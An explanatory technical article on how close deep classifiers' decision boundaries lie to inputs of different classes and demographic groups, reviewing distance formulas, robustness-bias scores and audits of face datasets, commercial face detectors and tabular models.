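# Why the decision boundaries of deep networks leave some classes and groups fragile

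## What does it mean for a class or group to be fragile, and how is it measured?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a row of figures about a loan applicant, to one of a fixed list of classes. Many classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations. A training procedure uses labelled examples to set the adjustable constants in these operations, called weights. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. A function called the softmax often converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities.

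An image made of d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions, and a classifier divides that space into regions assigned to different classes. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes are tied. In deep networks, it tends to lie very close to ordinary inputs. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph of a whale that a network labels "turtle" after a change almost too faint to see. A small change chosen to alter the prediction is called an adversarial perturbation. An input's boundary distance is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes its prediction. Length here usually means Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number, though some work uses the largest change to any single number.

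A class, or a group of people in the data, is fragile when its correctly classified inputs lie closer to the decision boundary than those of other classes or groups.

### Why accuracy does not reveal it

Accuracy measures how often inputs fall on the correct side of the decision boundary, but not how far they are from it. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a drawing of two classes, each containing round points and crosses. Two boundaries each separate the classes without error. Suppose an attacker can move any point by up to a fixed distance, called the budget. With the first boundary, the attacker can move 70% of the round points and 30% of the crosses to the wrong side. With the second, the attacker can do this to 30% of each. No test based on predictions and labels alone can distinguish the two classifiers, but the first leaves the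 round points more than twice as exposed as the crosses. The paper uses the term "robustness bias" for a marked difference in distance to the boundary between one part of a dataset and the rest.

Whether a difference shows up depends on how one divides the data. In the slides for their conference talk, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2021) give a smaller example with a red class and a blue class, each containing circles and X's. For one boundary, half of the points in each class lie farther from the boundary than the budget, so the classes look equally safe. If the same points are grouped by shape, two thirds of the circles lie beyond the budget, but only one third of the X's do.

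Being close to the boundary is a disadvantage when nobody wants the prediction to change, as with fragile classes, but people who want a different decision are worse off the farther they are from it. In *FaiR-N*, Sharma, Gee and colleagues (2020) consider people whom a model has refused a loan, for whom the distance to the boundary is the change they would have to make to be accepted. In their example, a woman must raise her income by $10,000 while a man with similar features needs $5,000 more, so she is farther from the boundary. They too argue that error rates do not capture this, because a perfectly accurate classifier with equal numbers of men and women in each class passes the usual error-based tests of fairness even if the women it turns down are farther from the boundary on average.

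### The distance formula

For a linear classifier the distance has an exact formula. With two classes, such a classifier computes f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each number in the input and b is a constant, and it predicts one class if f is positive and the other if f is negative. The boundary is the flat surface f(x) = 0, and the shortest way there runs at right angles to it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the shortest change as −f(x)·w/‖w‖², whose length is

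d(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖

with ‖w‖ standing for the Euclidean length of w. With more classes, one flat surface separates the predicted class from each rival. The distance to a rival is the predicted class's lead over it divided by the length of the difference between their weights, and the boundary distance is the smallest of these. The nearest rival need not be the runner-up. If the predicted class leads one rival by 2 points and another by 4, and the weight differences have lengths 1 and 4, the distances are 2 and 1, and the smallest change leads to the class with the lower score.

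A deep network's boundary bends, so the formula no longer holds exactly. Near a given input, however, one can replace the network by its linear approximation at that point. Let m(x) be the logit margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other, and ∇m(x) its gradient, the list of rates at which the margin changes as each number in the input changes. Taking the runner-up as the nearest rival, the boundary distance of a correctly classified input is then, to first order,

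d(x) ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖

Nanda and colleagues use a formula of this form to train networks with less robustness bias. Sharma and colleagues take the formula from earlier work and write it with softmax outputs instead of logits. If length is defined as the largest change to any one number, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values in the gradient, so the definition of length can affect which class is measured as closer.

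A class can be fragile because its margins are small or because the margin falls steeply as the input changes. If inputs of one class have a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 2, and inputs of another have a margin of 4 and a gradient of length 8, dividing margin by gradient length puts both about 0.5 from the boundary, although the network looks far more confident about the second. Multiplying all logits by ten would make it look even more confident but leave every distance unchanged, because the margin and gradient grow by the same factor.

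Sharma and colleagues drop the denominator during training and use only the gap between two logits, because a gradient inside the training objective would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. In their experiments, models trained either way had similar accuracy, fairness and robustness. Their argument that the gap approximates the distance near the boundary is less convincing. At one step they use the slope of the softmax with respect to its logits, which is 0.25 at a tie, in place of its slope with respect to the input, and this makes the gradient of the gap come out at about 1. In a one-dimensional classifier whose gap is 10x, where x is the input, the gap overstates the distance tenfold at every point, even near the boundary. Comparing two classes by their logit gaps alone is therefore safe only where the network is about equally steep around both.

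### From single inputs to a group

Nanda and colleagues describe a whole group P with a curve, I(t), which gives the share of the group's members that the classifier gets right and that lie farther than t from the boundary. At t = 0 the curve equals the group's accuracy, and it falls as t grows, sooner for a fragile group. In the first drawing, the curve at the attacker's budget is down to 30% for the round points and 70% for the crosses, a difference of 40 percentage points. In the second drawing there is no difference at that budget. Two curves can also cross, which means that the group more exposed to tiny changes is safer against larger ones.

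Their robustness-bias score averages over all budgets by using the area A under the curve:

σ(P) = (A of the group − A of the others) / A of the others

A score of 0 means no difference, and a negative score means the group is closer to the boundary than the rest. As printed, the formula adds up the curves of all the other groups, which would give each of 100 equally robust classes a score of about −0.99. A caption in the same paper describes this notation as a mean, and the score makes sense only if the curves are averaged.

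The area under such a curve equals the average boundary distance in the group, counting the distance as 0 for every member that the classifier gets wrong. A score of −0.3 therefore means that the group's average distance is 30% shorter than that of the others. Because errors count as 0, lower accuracy also lowers the score. Suppose the correctly classified inputs of two groups lie at the same average distance of 1, but the classifier is right on 70% of one group and 90% of the other. The areas are 0.7 and 0.9, so the first group gets a score of −0.22 even though it isn't fragile. Nanda and colleagues avoid this problem in their definition for a single budget by comparing only correctly classified inputs.

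### Robust error and adversarial training

Much of the literature fixes one budget, ε, and counts. Clean error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Robust error adds those that a change of length at most ε could make it get wrong. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, accordingly split the robust error of each class in two:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

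where boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary. In one of their networks the class "car" had a clean error of 6.1% and a robust error of 34.3%, which leaves a boundary error of 28.2%. The network had learned from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. On the curve described above, robust error is simply the part missing from 100% at t = ε.

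Xu and colleagues call robustness equalized when robust error is about the same for every class. Equal boundary distances don't guarantee this, because a class with many clean errors can have a higher robust error even if its correctly classified inputs lie as far from the boundary as those of other classes. Measuring robust error at a single perturbation budget can also hide differences between classes. When Xu and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 of 255 levels, a network with ordinary training had a robust error of 100% in every class, even though the classes' boundary distances may have differed.

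Adversarial training, the most common defence, builds the budget into the training objective:

minimise over f: average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x+δ), y) ]

L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction for input x gets worse given its true label y. The inner maximum represents an attacker choosing the change δ, no longer than ε, that raises the loss most. The outer minimum represents training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered examples. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the usual substitute is projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest and shortens δ to length ε whenever it gets longer. Because the objective is an average over all examples, it can improve even when the loss on one class rises, as long as the loss on others falls enough.

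### Estimating the distance in a deep network

The first-order formula is only as accurate as the linear approximation behind it, and finding the exact nearest point on a network's boundary is infeasible. Researchers therefore bound the distance from above and below. If the network assigns a different label to an altered image at distance r from the original, the boundary is at most r away, so every successful attack gives an upper bound.

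DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the linear formula repeatedly. At each step it linearises the network around the current point, computes the distance to the linearised boundary with each rival class, and moves to the nearest one. It stops when the prediction changes, then lengthens the total change by 2% to make sure that the image has crossed the boundary. The procedure is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that it is not guaranteed to find the smallest change. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead searches for a change by jointly minimising its length and a penalty for failing to alter the prediction.

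A loose upper bound can reverse a comparison. In 2015 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested two networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. By DeepFool's estimate, CaffeNet was more robust than GoogLeNet, with an average distance of 0.27% of the image vector's length against 0.19%. A cruder, single-step attack gave 3.5% for CaffeNet and 4.7% for GoogLeNet, which are more than ten times as large and in the reverse order. The same problem can affect comparisons between classes within one network, because a class looks more robust than it is when the attack works less efficiently on it.

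Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, but for a smoothed classifier rather than the original network. The smoothed classifier takes a majority vote, or an average, of the network's outputs over many copies of the input with random noise added. The more lopsided the vote, the larger the radius around the input within which the smoothed classifier's prediction provably stays the same, with high probability. Attacks on the original network give upper bounds for that network instead. Proving that one group lies closer to the boundary than another requires an upper bound on the first group's average distance that is below a lower bound on the second's, both for the same classifier. A pair of curves from a single attack can't prove this because it gives only upper bounds.

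Nanda and colleagues tested how often the estimates at least identify the right groups. They used logistic regression, a linear classifier for which they could compute distances to the boundary exactly, and 151 groups from CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100, and the face datasets Adience and UTKFace. For each group, they checked whether an estimate gave the robustness-bias score the same sign as the exact computation. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner each matched the sign for 125 groups (83%) and smoothing for 101 (67%), compared with about 75 expected by chance.

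DeepFool's formula is exact for a linear classifier, so theory would suggest a higher result than the attacks gave. Nanda and colleagues report the 26 mismatches but do not explain them. The result also applies mostly to things rather than people, since 130 of the 151 groups are classes from the CIFAR datasets.

For deep networks, there is no exact answer to compare the estimates with. On five convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner agreed on the sign of the difference in 708 of 755 comparisons (94%). However, both attacks follow the same network's gradients, so they could miss the same part of the boundary and still agree. Smoothing agreed with the attacks in 80 to 83% of cases on Adience and about 75% on UTKFace and CIFAR-10, but only 54% on CIFAR-100. Nanda and colleagues advise against reading much into the smoothing figures, because smoothing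 measures a modified classifier, and averaging over noise can itself change the size of each class's region. The sign also doesn't show how large the difference is. The evidence is stronger where the attacks and smoothing agree on the sign for every network, as they do for some of the age and ethnic groups in UTKFace.

### Certified scores, class by class

A more recent line of work does without both attacks and noise. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, rescale a classifier's outputs to lie between 0 and 1 and give each input the score

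g(x) = √(π/2) × max{output of the correct class − highest other output, 0}

which runs from 0 for a wrong prediction to about 1.25. They average it over images from a generative model, a network that produces new images resembling real ones. Each image takes one pass through the classifier, which made the method 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. Their theorem presents the average as a certified lower bound on the mean Euclidean boundary distance over the generated images.

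Since the method needs only outputs, outsiders can apply it to commercial systems. Li and colleagues scored six online services that classify gender from a face, using 500 generated faces for each group. All six scored lower on faces with glasses than on faces without. They checked this result for one service, DeepFace, with an attack. Afterward, 65.8% of the faces with glasses kept the right label, compared with 89.0% of those without. The faces with glasses also had the lower score, 0.763 compared with 0.969. Another classifier supplied the labels treated as right in this experiment.

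In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) adapted the method to measure classes by averaging g over each class separately. They summarised the results with the gap between the best and worst class, the worst class's score, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from economics that is 0 when all classes score the same. To penalise unevenness when ranking models, they also subtracted a multiple of the gap from the average score. They applied these measures to 22 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers built to withstand attacks. "Cat" scored lowest in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models and "dog" in the other four, while "automobile" scored highest in ten. In two of the five ImageNet models, the weakest class scored 0.000.

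Shah and colleagues also observe that models with a higher overall score have a wider gap between classes, and they read this as a tension between robustness and fairness. Some of their CIFAR-10 models, under their RobustBench names, show how far that depends on the measure:

| Model | Overall score | Gap, best to worst class | Gini coefficient | Lowest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin_WRN_ext | 0.526 | 0.319 | 0.105 | cat, 0.335 |
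| Augustin2020 | 0.488 | 0.435 | 0.142 | cat, 0.218 |
| Rebuffi_R18 | 0.302 | 0.326 | 0.193 | cat, 0.121 |
| Engstrom2019 | 0.126 | 0.234 | 0.327 | dog, 0.024 |
| Wu2020 | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.194 | dog, 0.047 |

Stronger models mostly have wider gaps but lower relative inequality. A model whose scores are all near zero cannot have a wide gap. In Augustin_WRN_ext, even the cat class scores higher than the best class in Wu2020, which reaches 0.158, so the larger gap in Augustin_WRN_ext does not seem to leave any class worse off.

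Sampling error limits how finely class scores can be compared. With 1,000 images for each of ten classes, Shah and colleagues calculate that every class score lies within 0.069 of its true value with 95% probability. The gap between two classes can therefore be off by twice that, about 0.14, and three of the 17 CIFAR-10 models have gaps smaller than this. ImageNet's test set has 50 images per class, so the same formula gives a margin of about 0.41 on each score. The bound is cautious, but a score of zero for one of ImageNet's thousand classes is still weak evidence about that class.

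A more basic problem with calling the score "certified" is that it uses only a classifier's outputs at a single point, which contain no information about how steeply they change around it. Suppose the input is one number between 0 and 1, and the classifier switches class at 0.5 so abruptly that at 0.51 it already gives the correct class a probability of 99.99%. The score at 0.51 is about 1.25, but the boundary is only 0.01 away. The theorem as stated puts no limit on steepness, so it cannot hold for every classifier. A guarantee of this kind does hold for outputs averaged over random noise, as in randomized smoothing, because averaging limits how steep they can be. Li and colleagues, however, compute their score from a single unaveraged pass.

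In Li and colleagues' own tests, the score stayed below the Carlini-Wagner attack distance, as a lower bound should. This held on 20 generated images and on average for the 17 CIFAR-10 models, whose scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.58 and attack distances from 1.08 to 1.94. But an attack distance is itself only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, so this comparison could have disproved the claim but can't confirm it. The score also depends on the temperature, a constant that sharpens or flattens the model's outputs. When Li and colleagues tuned the temperature to make the score's ranking of models better match attack results, one model's score rose from 0.112 to 0.909 even though its decision boundary hadn't changed. Shah and colleagues instead tune it to match the ranking by clean accuracy. They assume that more accurate models are also more robust, which they concede may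 not hold across different kinds of architecture.

For comparisons between classes, GF-Score is best treated as a measure of average confidence in the correct class. It will detect fragility that comes from small margins, but it can miss fragility that arises because the network's outputs change sharply around a class's inputs.

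## Which classes and groups have been found fragile, and does the pattern hold across models?

Much of the evidence comes from an audit of four image datasets that Nanda and colleagues presented at a conference in 2021. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 60,000 small photographs, 10,000 of them for testing. The researchers used CIFAR-100 twice, once with its 100 classes and once with the 20 broader classes that group them. Adience and UTKFace contain photographs of faces, from which the classifier had to predict a person's age bracket. The researchers used other labels on these photographs to divide people by gender in both face datasets and by ethnicity in UTKFace. They call predicting age from a face a flawed task and the demographic labels reductive, and use both only to show that a difference in robustness can exist.

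The researchers tested five convolutional networks published between 2012 and 2017: AlexNet, VGG19, ResNet50, DenseNet121 and SqueezeNet. All five had been pre-trained to classify ImageNet images, and the researchers then trained them further on each dataset. For comparison, they trained a simpler convolutional network from scratch on each face dataset, two more networks on the CIFAR images, and logistic regression on every dataset.

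| Dataset | Classes | Test accuracy of the deep networks | Median boundary distance, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 77–92% | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 40–71% | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100, broad classes | 20 | 55–81% | 0.06 |
| Adience | 8 age brackets | 46–51% | 0.38 |
| UTKFace | 5 age brackets | 66–71% | 0.12 |

The distances are comparable only within a dataset. Before training, the researchers divided Adience's pixel values by about 0.23 and left UTKFace's unchanged, so the same change to a photograph is more than four times as large in Adience. If they measured distances after this step, the median for Adience is about 0.09 in UTKFace's units, which is smaller than UTKFace's median.

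### What the audit found

On UTKFace, distances estimated by randomized smoothing showed the age class 40–60 and faces labelled "black" closer to the boundary than the rest in every fully trained network, and the class 0–15 and faces labelled "asian" farther away. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack gave similar results. The classes 15–25 and 60+ were fragile in some networks but not in others. Even where the same group was worse off in every network, the size of the difference varied widely. In one example, a change of length 0.5 altered the predicted age bracket of a woman labelled "black" but not that of a man labelled "white".

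Gender mattered less, with hardly any difference between men and women on Adience. When Nanda and colleagues computed exact distances to the decision boundary for logistic regression on UTKFace, the distances for faces labelled "black" differed from the rest, but those for women's faces did not. The differences between classes under logistic regression were largest on UTKFace and both versions of CIFAR-100, where a few classes lay much farther from the boundary than most.

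### Does a stable pattern come from the data?

Nanda and colleagues infer that the data partly explains why a group is fragile in every network, and that the boundary each network learned partly explains why a group's position changes between networks. Shah and colleagues similarly suggest that the class "cat", the weakest in most of their CIFAR-10 models, is weak because of an intrinsic property of the data rather than because of training.

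The UTKFace results are unlikely to be a coincidence if the six networks are independent, but five of them started from weights trained on ImageNet. If each network were independently and equally likely to place a group on either side of the average, all six would agree with probability 1/32. Among UTKFace's 12 groups (five age brackets, two genders and five ethnic labels), we would then expect about 0.4 unanimous results, and there were at least four. But if the five pretrained networks share their weaknesses and effectively count as one, the sixth would agree with them half the time by chance. Shah and colleagues' models also have similar training, because developers built all of them to withstand attacks, so they cannot show whether "cat" would also come last after ordinary training.

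Pre-training probably doesn't fully explain the UTKFace results. The network trained only on UTKFace showed the same four tendencies, and faces labelled "black" also stood out in logistic regression, which has neither pre-training nor convolutions. All these models learned from the same photographs and labels, so it is reasonable to infer that something about the dataset matters. That could be the faces themselves, the number of photographs of each group, their quality, or the labels.

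Nanda and colleagues did not equalize group sizes, so a group might be fragile only because the networks saw few examples of it. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) uses a design that could test this. The study deliberately skewed the shares of age groups and sexes in the training data, then tested every classifier on the same balanced set. It measured ordinary performance, but the same design could be used to measure boundary distances.

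The 2021 audit also did not control for image quality, which can affect an image's distance from the decision boundary. For example, suppose a linear classifier has two classes and no constant term, so that f(x) = w·x. Halving the brightness of every pixel halves f(x) but leaves w unchanged, so the boundary distance |f(x)|/‖w‖ also halves. A group whose photographs are darker or have less contrast could therefore lie closer to the boundary even if the classifier treats faces of all groups alike. Deep networks may not behave this simply, but comparing groups at matched brightness and contrast would test for this effect.

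The results for age and ethnicity may also overlap, because the networks predicted age and Nanda and colleagues scored ethnic groups without separating them by age. Suppose children's faces lie at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary and adults' at 0.5, whatever their ethnicity. A group with 40% children then has an average distance of 0.7, and one with 10% children has an average of 0.55, or 21% less. If the faces labelled "asian" include more children than the others, the robustness of the class 0–15 could account for part of their advantage. Comparing ethnic groups within each age bracket would test this.

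The researchers' choice of age brackets might also contribute. A face in the 40–60 bracket can be misclassified into a younger or an older bracket, whereas a face in the 0–15 bracket has only one neighbouring bracket. This would make the middle brackets more fragile. It does not fully explain the pattern, since the 60+ bracket also has only one neighbour and was not consistently robust.

The networks misclassified about 30% of the test faces in UTKFace and about half of those in Adience. Because errors lower the robustness-bias score, a group could score low in every network simply because its ages are harder to classify.

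The other half of the inference attributes a changing pattern to the learned boundary, but a group's measured score can also change sign when its true score is close to zero, because of small estimation errors or different random starting weights. The comparisons used one trained network per architecture, so they cannot separate the effect of the architecture from random variation between training runs. Training each architecture several times would show how much the scores vary between runs.

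### How early the differences appear

Nanda and colleagues also measured the five pre-trained networks before training had finished. They compared the sign of each score after one epoch, meaning one pass through the training data, with its final sign. The matches, out of 755 comparisons, were:

| Estimate | Same sign after one epoch | Same sign halfway through training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 637 (84%) | 671 (89%) |
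| Carlini-Wagner | 621 (82%) | 665 (88%) |

They overstate the result when they conclude that much more than 80% of the final behaviour is settled after the first epoch, because a sign has only two values and would often match by luck. If a share s of the signs were settled and the rest matched half the time, the total share of matches would be s + (1 − s)/2. The observed 84% and 82% then imply that s is about 69% and 64%. Most of the comparisons also involve CIFAR classes rather than people.

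For UTKFace, Nanda and colleagues compared the pre-trained networks with the one they trained from scratch. After one epoch, the network trained from scratch scored near zero for most groups, while the pre-trained networks' scores already differed between groups. They conclude that pre-trained networks bring in biases from their earlier data, which can persist through further training. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), a review, likewise lists biased representations from pre-training among the proposed causes of unequal robustness.

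The comparison is too weak to support this conclusion. After one epoch the network trained from scratch was still close to guessing, as Nanda and colleagues note, so differences could hardly have appeared yet. The pre-trained networks started with useful features and learned the new task faster, so they might have developed the same differences sooner rather than inherited them. The network trained from scratch also had a different design. A better test would train the same design with and without pre-training, or with several kinds of pre-training, and compare the finished networks.

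Medical researchers have since run experiments of this kind on ordinary errors. Their systems often add a small classifier to an encoder, a pre-trained network that turns an image into a list of features. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tests 133 models for chest X-rays, skin images and retinal images, made by fitting logistic regression to the features of 13 public encoders. It repeats the chest X-ray tests with 299 more models, built on 22 encoders that the researchers pre-trained with different data and objectives, and on one encoder with random weights. According to the paper's full title, the differences between groups arise at the decision threshold that all groups share. If the same were true of robustness, changing the encoder might do little to remove a difference. But the study compares error rates on unaltered images and does not measure distances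 to the decision boundary.

Other results suggest that the choice of pre-trained model does matter. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) compares models that learned from images paired with text. After further training, MedCLIP-ViT had a gap of 12.6 percentage points between the genders in F1, a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, while GLoRIA had a gap of 2.5 points. The gap between age groups was 7.1 points for MedCLIP-ViT and 0.4 for GLoRIA. GLoRIA's small age gap came with low performance for everyone, with an F1 between 47.1% and 50.9% across the demographic groups.

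If many developers build on the same encoder, their systems could share its weaknesses. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) raises this concern about Rad-DINO, a pre-trained model for chest X-rays, and cites evidence that such general-purpose models can encode traits like race and sex more strongly than models built for one task. When several products built on one encoder show the same pattern, they provide weaker evidence that it holds across models than independently developed systems would.

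### Face detectors under image corruption

Two members of Nanda's team later examined commercial products. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) tested the face detectors that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sold as online services in May 2021. A face detector finds faces in a picture, usually before other software identifies the person or estimates their age.

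The researchers took 66,662 photographs from the datasets Adience, UTKFace, MIAP (people in everyday scenes) and Casual Conversations (videos of actors). To limit imbalance, they used at most 1,500 photographs for each combination of traits. They altered every photograph in 75 ways, applying 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, snow and contrast changes, at five levels of severity. With the originals, this made 5,066,312 images for each service.

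None of the datasets marked where the faces were, so Dooley and colleagues used the number of faces detected in the unaltered photograph as the correct answer. They counted an error whenever a corrupted version gave a different number. On 772 photographs that they marked by hand, this measure correlated closely (0.91) with a standard measure of detection quality. But it records no error when a detector misses someone both before and after the corruption, so a group that the detectors often miss would look more robust than it is. This effect was probably small, because they put the error rate on unaltered photographs far below 1%, compared with at least 7% on corrupted ones for every service and dataset.

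| Dataset | Groups compared | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations | bright / dim lighting | 7.8% / 12.5% |
| Casual Conversations | lighter / darker skin | 8.5% / 9.7% |
| Casual Conversations | feminine / masculine | 8.9% / 9.6% |
| Adience | feminine / masculine | 18.8% / 19.8% |
| MIAP | feminine / masculine | 13.7% / 15.4% |
| UTKFace | feminine / masculine | about 9.0% for both |

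Errors rose with age in all four datasets and for all three services. The odds of an error were 31% higher for the oldest group than for the youngest in Adience and 38% higher in MIAP. The difference by skin type was largest among men aged 19 to 45, where the detectors made 27 errors on darker-skinned subjects for every 20 on lighter-skinned ones. The researchers did not expect the higher error for men, since earlier studies of facial analysis had mostly found women at a disadvantage. They suggest that hair might make women's heads take up more of the picture, but they had no data to test this.

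Lighting had a larger effect than skin type or gender, and it also seems to account for part of the difference between skin types. The overall error rates correspond to an odds ratio of about 1.16 between darker and lighter skin. Dooley and colleagues report a ratio of 1.09 among brightly lit videos and 1.03 among dim ones. Both are lower than the overall ratio, as expected if darker-skinned actors appeared more often in dim videos. The regressions behind these two ratios might also adjust for age and gender, so the comparison is approximate.

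In a follow-up, *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) added three academic detectors: MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face. They also replaced the count of faces with average precision, which measures how well the boxes drawn around faces in the corrupted picture match those in the original. Testing six detectors on four datasets gave 24 comparisons each for age and gender. Detectors did worse on the oldest people than on middle-aged people in all 24. They did worse on men than on women in 19, worse on women in four, and equally well on both in one. On the Casual Conversations dataset, all six detectors did worse on darker skin, and all but YOLO5Face did worse in dim light.

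The commercial detectors showed differences at least as large as those of the academic detectors, whose published training procedures included no steps to make them fair. Dooley and colleagues conclude that any efforts the companies made to reduce these differences had generally not worked.

The age result is consistent across six detectors from different developers and four separately collected datasets, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one dataset and is better evidence of a general pattern than anything in the UTKFace audit. But the detectors could still have learned from similar photographs in which older people were rare, and nobody outside the companies knows what data their products used. Dooley and colleagues say they do not examine causes. Their figures describe products from 2021 and 2022 and may not apply to later versions.

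### Corruption error and boundary distance

These results do not show that older people's faces lie closer to a decision boundary. Boundary distance is measured in the direction where the classifier is weakest, while noise and blur change a picture in ways that don't depend on the classifier. If the boundary is flat and lies at distance D, a random change in d dimensions typically has to be about D√d long to reach it. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, so random noise would typically have to be nearly 400 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation. Two groups can have the same boundary distance but differ in how much blur or darkening it takes to push their images across the boundary.

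Strong corruption can also destroy the information that any detector would need. If a face is 80 brightness levels lighter than its background, noise of about 20 levels leaves it visible, but the same noise can hide a face that differs by only 20 levels. This could explain part of the result for dim light, and Dooley and colleagues also suggest pixel intensity as a reason for the differences by lighting and skin type. The smallest adversarial perturbations are usually far too faint to hide a face, so corruption error can't be used as a measure of distance to the boundary. It does measure how well a system handles poor pictures, which are the more common problem for most users.

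### Audits from 2025 and 2026

More recent audits often measure either robustness or differences between groups, but not both. *FairSAM* (2025) notes that few methods address fairness between groups when images are corrupted. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) compares 11 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, under 133 image-corruption settings. The models come from four families (Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma). It reports weaknesses specific to each family and finds that robustness does not simply follow from model size. The family-specific weaknesses are another reason not to treat agreement between related models as independent evidence, but comparing families does not show which groups or classes are fragile.

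In the master's thesis *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models*, Mithila (2026) reports that Gemma-3, a Google vision-language model, sometimes described a person's gender differently when she rotated the photograph. In one case, it described an elderly man as an animal. These case studies cover only a few pictures, so they show that such failures occur, but not whether they affect one group more often than another.

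Medical and driving audits tend to divide the data by the condition of the image. *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark for models that read retinal photographs, defines robustness as the difference in performance between photographs of adequate and inadequate quality. It also compares age groups and sexes, but it computes the quality gap only for all patients combined, to avoid creating many small groups. A model could therefore lose accuracy on poor photographs mainly among older patients without the robustness figure showing it. The poor photographs also show different eyes from the good ones, so sicker patients might account for some of the gap. For self-driving cars, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) divides pedestrians by pose and by how much of them is hidden. This shows which situations are difficult for a detector, but not how small a change to a picture would make it miss someone.

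*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) gives clearer evidence, from tabular data, that attacks can widen gaps between groups. Using Adult Income, a dataset of 45,222 people, Rivas and Frank trained logistic regression and a small neural network to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, without using sex as an input. They then attacked both models by changing six numerical entries, including age and working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each. Both models predicted a high income more often for men than for women, and the attack widened this gap from 18.95 to 23.85 percentage points for logistic regression and from 18.64 to 24.22 for the network. The gap widened in all three repetitions with both models.

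It might seem to follow that women are the fragile group, but Rivas and Frank's figures point the other way for people with low incomes. They split the gap in predictions, G, as follows:

G = p_m·H + (1 − p_m)·L + (p_m − p_w)·(t_w − f_w)

Here p_m and p_w are the shares of men and women who have a high income. H is the difference between men and women in the share of high earners the model correctly identifies, and L is the difference in the share of low earners it wrongly classes as high earners. The last bracket contains t_w and f_w, women's rates of correct and false predictions of a high income. An attack that causes errors lowers t_w and raises f_w, which shrinks this term because more men than women in the data have high incomes. H rose by only 1.8 points for logistic regression and fell by 1.6 for the network, so L must have risen by at least as much as G did, about 5 points in each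 model.

The attack thus raised the share of low earners misclassified as high earners more for men than for women. This may be because the models already gave men higher scores, which left more low-earning men just below the threshold. Among high earners, the change in the gap between the sexes was small compared with its variation between repetitions, and it went in opposite directions in the two models.

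## Does having few training examples bring the boundary closer to a class?

Unequal group sizes are one possible explanation for the differences in Nanda and colleagues' audit. A calculation with a single input number shows how unequal sizes can bring the boundary closer to the smaller class.

Suppose that the values of a common class follow a bell curve centred at −1 and those of a rare class follow one centred at +1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier predicts the rare class for every value above a threshold t. Its average error is lowest when t is the point at which a value is equally likely to come from either class. At a value x the rare curve is e^(2x) times as high as the common one. With R common examples for every rare one, the best threshold is therefore

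t = ln(R) / 2

| Common to rare | Threshold | Error, rare class | Error, common class | Average error | Mean boundary distance, rare | Mean boundary distance, common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 10 to 1 | 1.15 | 56.0% | 1.6% | 6.5% | 0.75 | 2.19 |

The distances are averages over correctly classified inputs only. At an imbalance of 10 to 1, the classifier often gets the rare class wrong, and even the members it classifies correctly are fragile. They lie about a third as far from the boundary, on average, as correctly classified members of the common class.

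A threshold of 1.15 gives the fewest errors if the classifier will later meet the two classes in the same proportions, so the shift is not a failure of training. That threshold is a bad choice if errors on both classes matter equally, or if the rare class is more common in use than in the training data. The shift comes from the classes having unequal numbers of examples, not from having few examples. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not remove it, because the calculation already assumes that both curves are known exactly.

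### Networks that fit every training example

The two curves overlap, so some errors are unavoidable, and the threshold only determines how they are divided between the classes. A deep network that trains for long enough gets almost every training example right, which leaves almost no training errors to move from one class to the other. One might therefore expect the shift to disappear.

It doesn't. Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on 25,250 CIFAR-10 images, with five common classes and five rare ones. At every ratio the network reached practically zero training error. On a balanced test set it made these errors:

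| Common to rare | Training images per rare class | Test error, rare classes | Test error, common classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2,525 | 13.8% | 19.2% |
| 5 to 1 | about 840 | 41.1% | 11.3% |
| 10 to 1 | about 460 | 58.8% | 10.6% |
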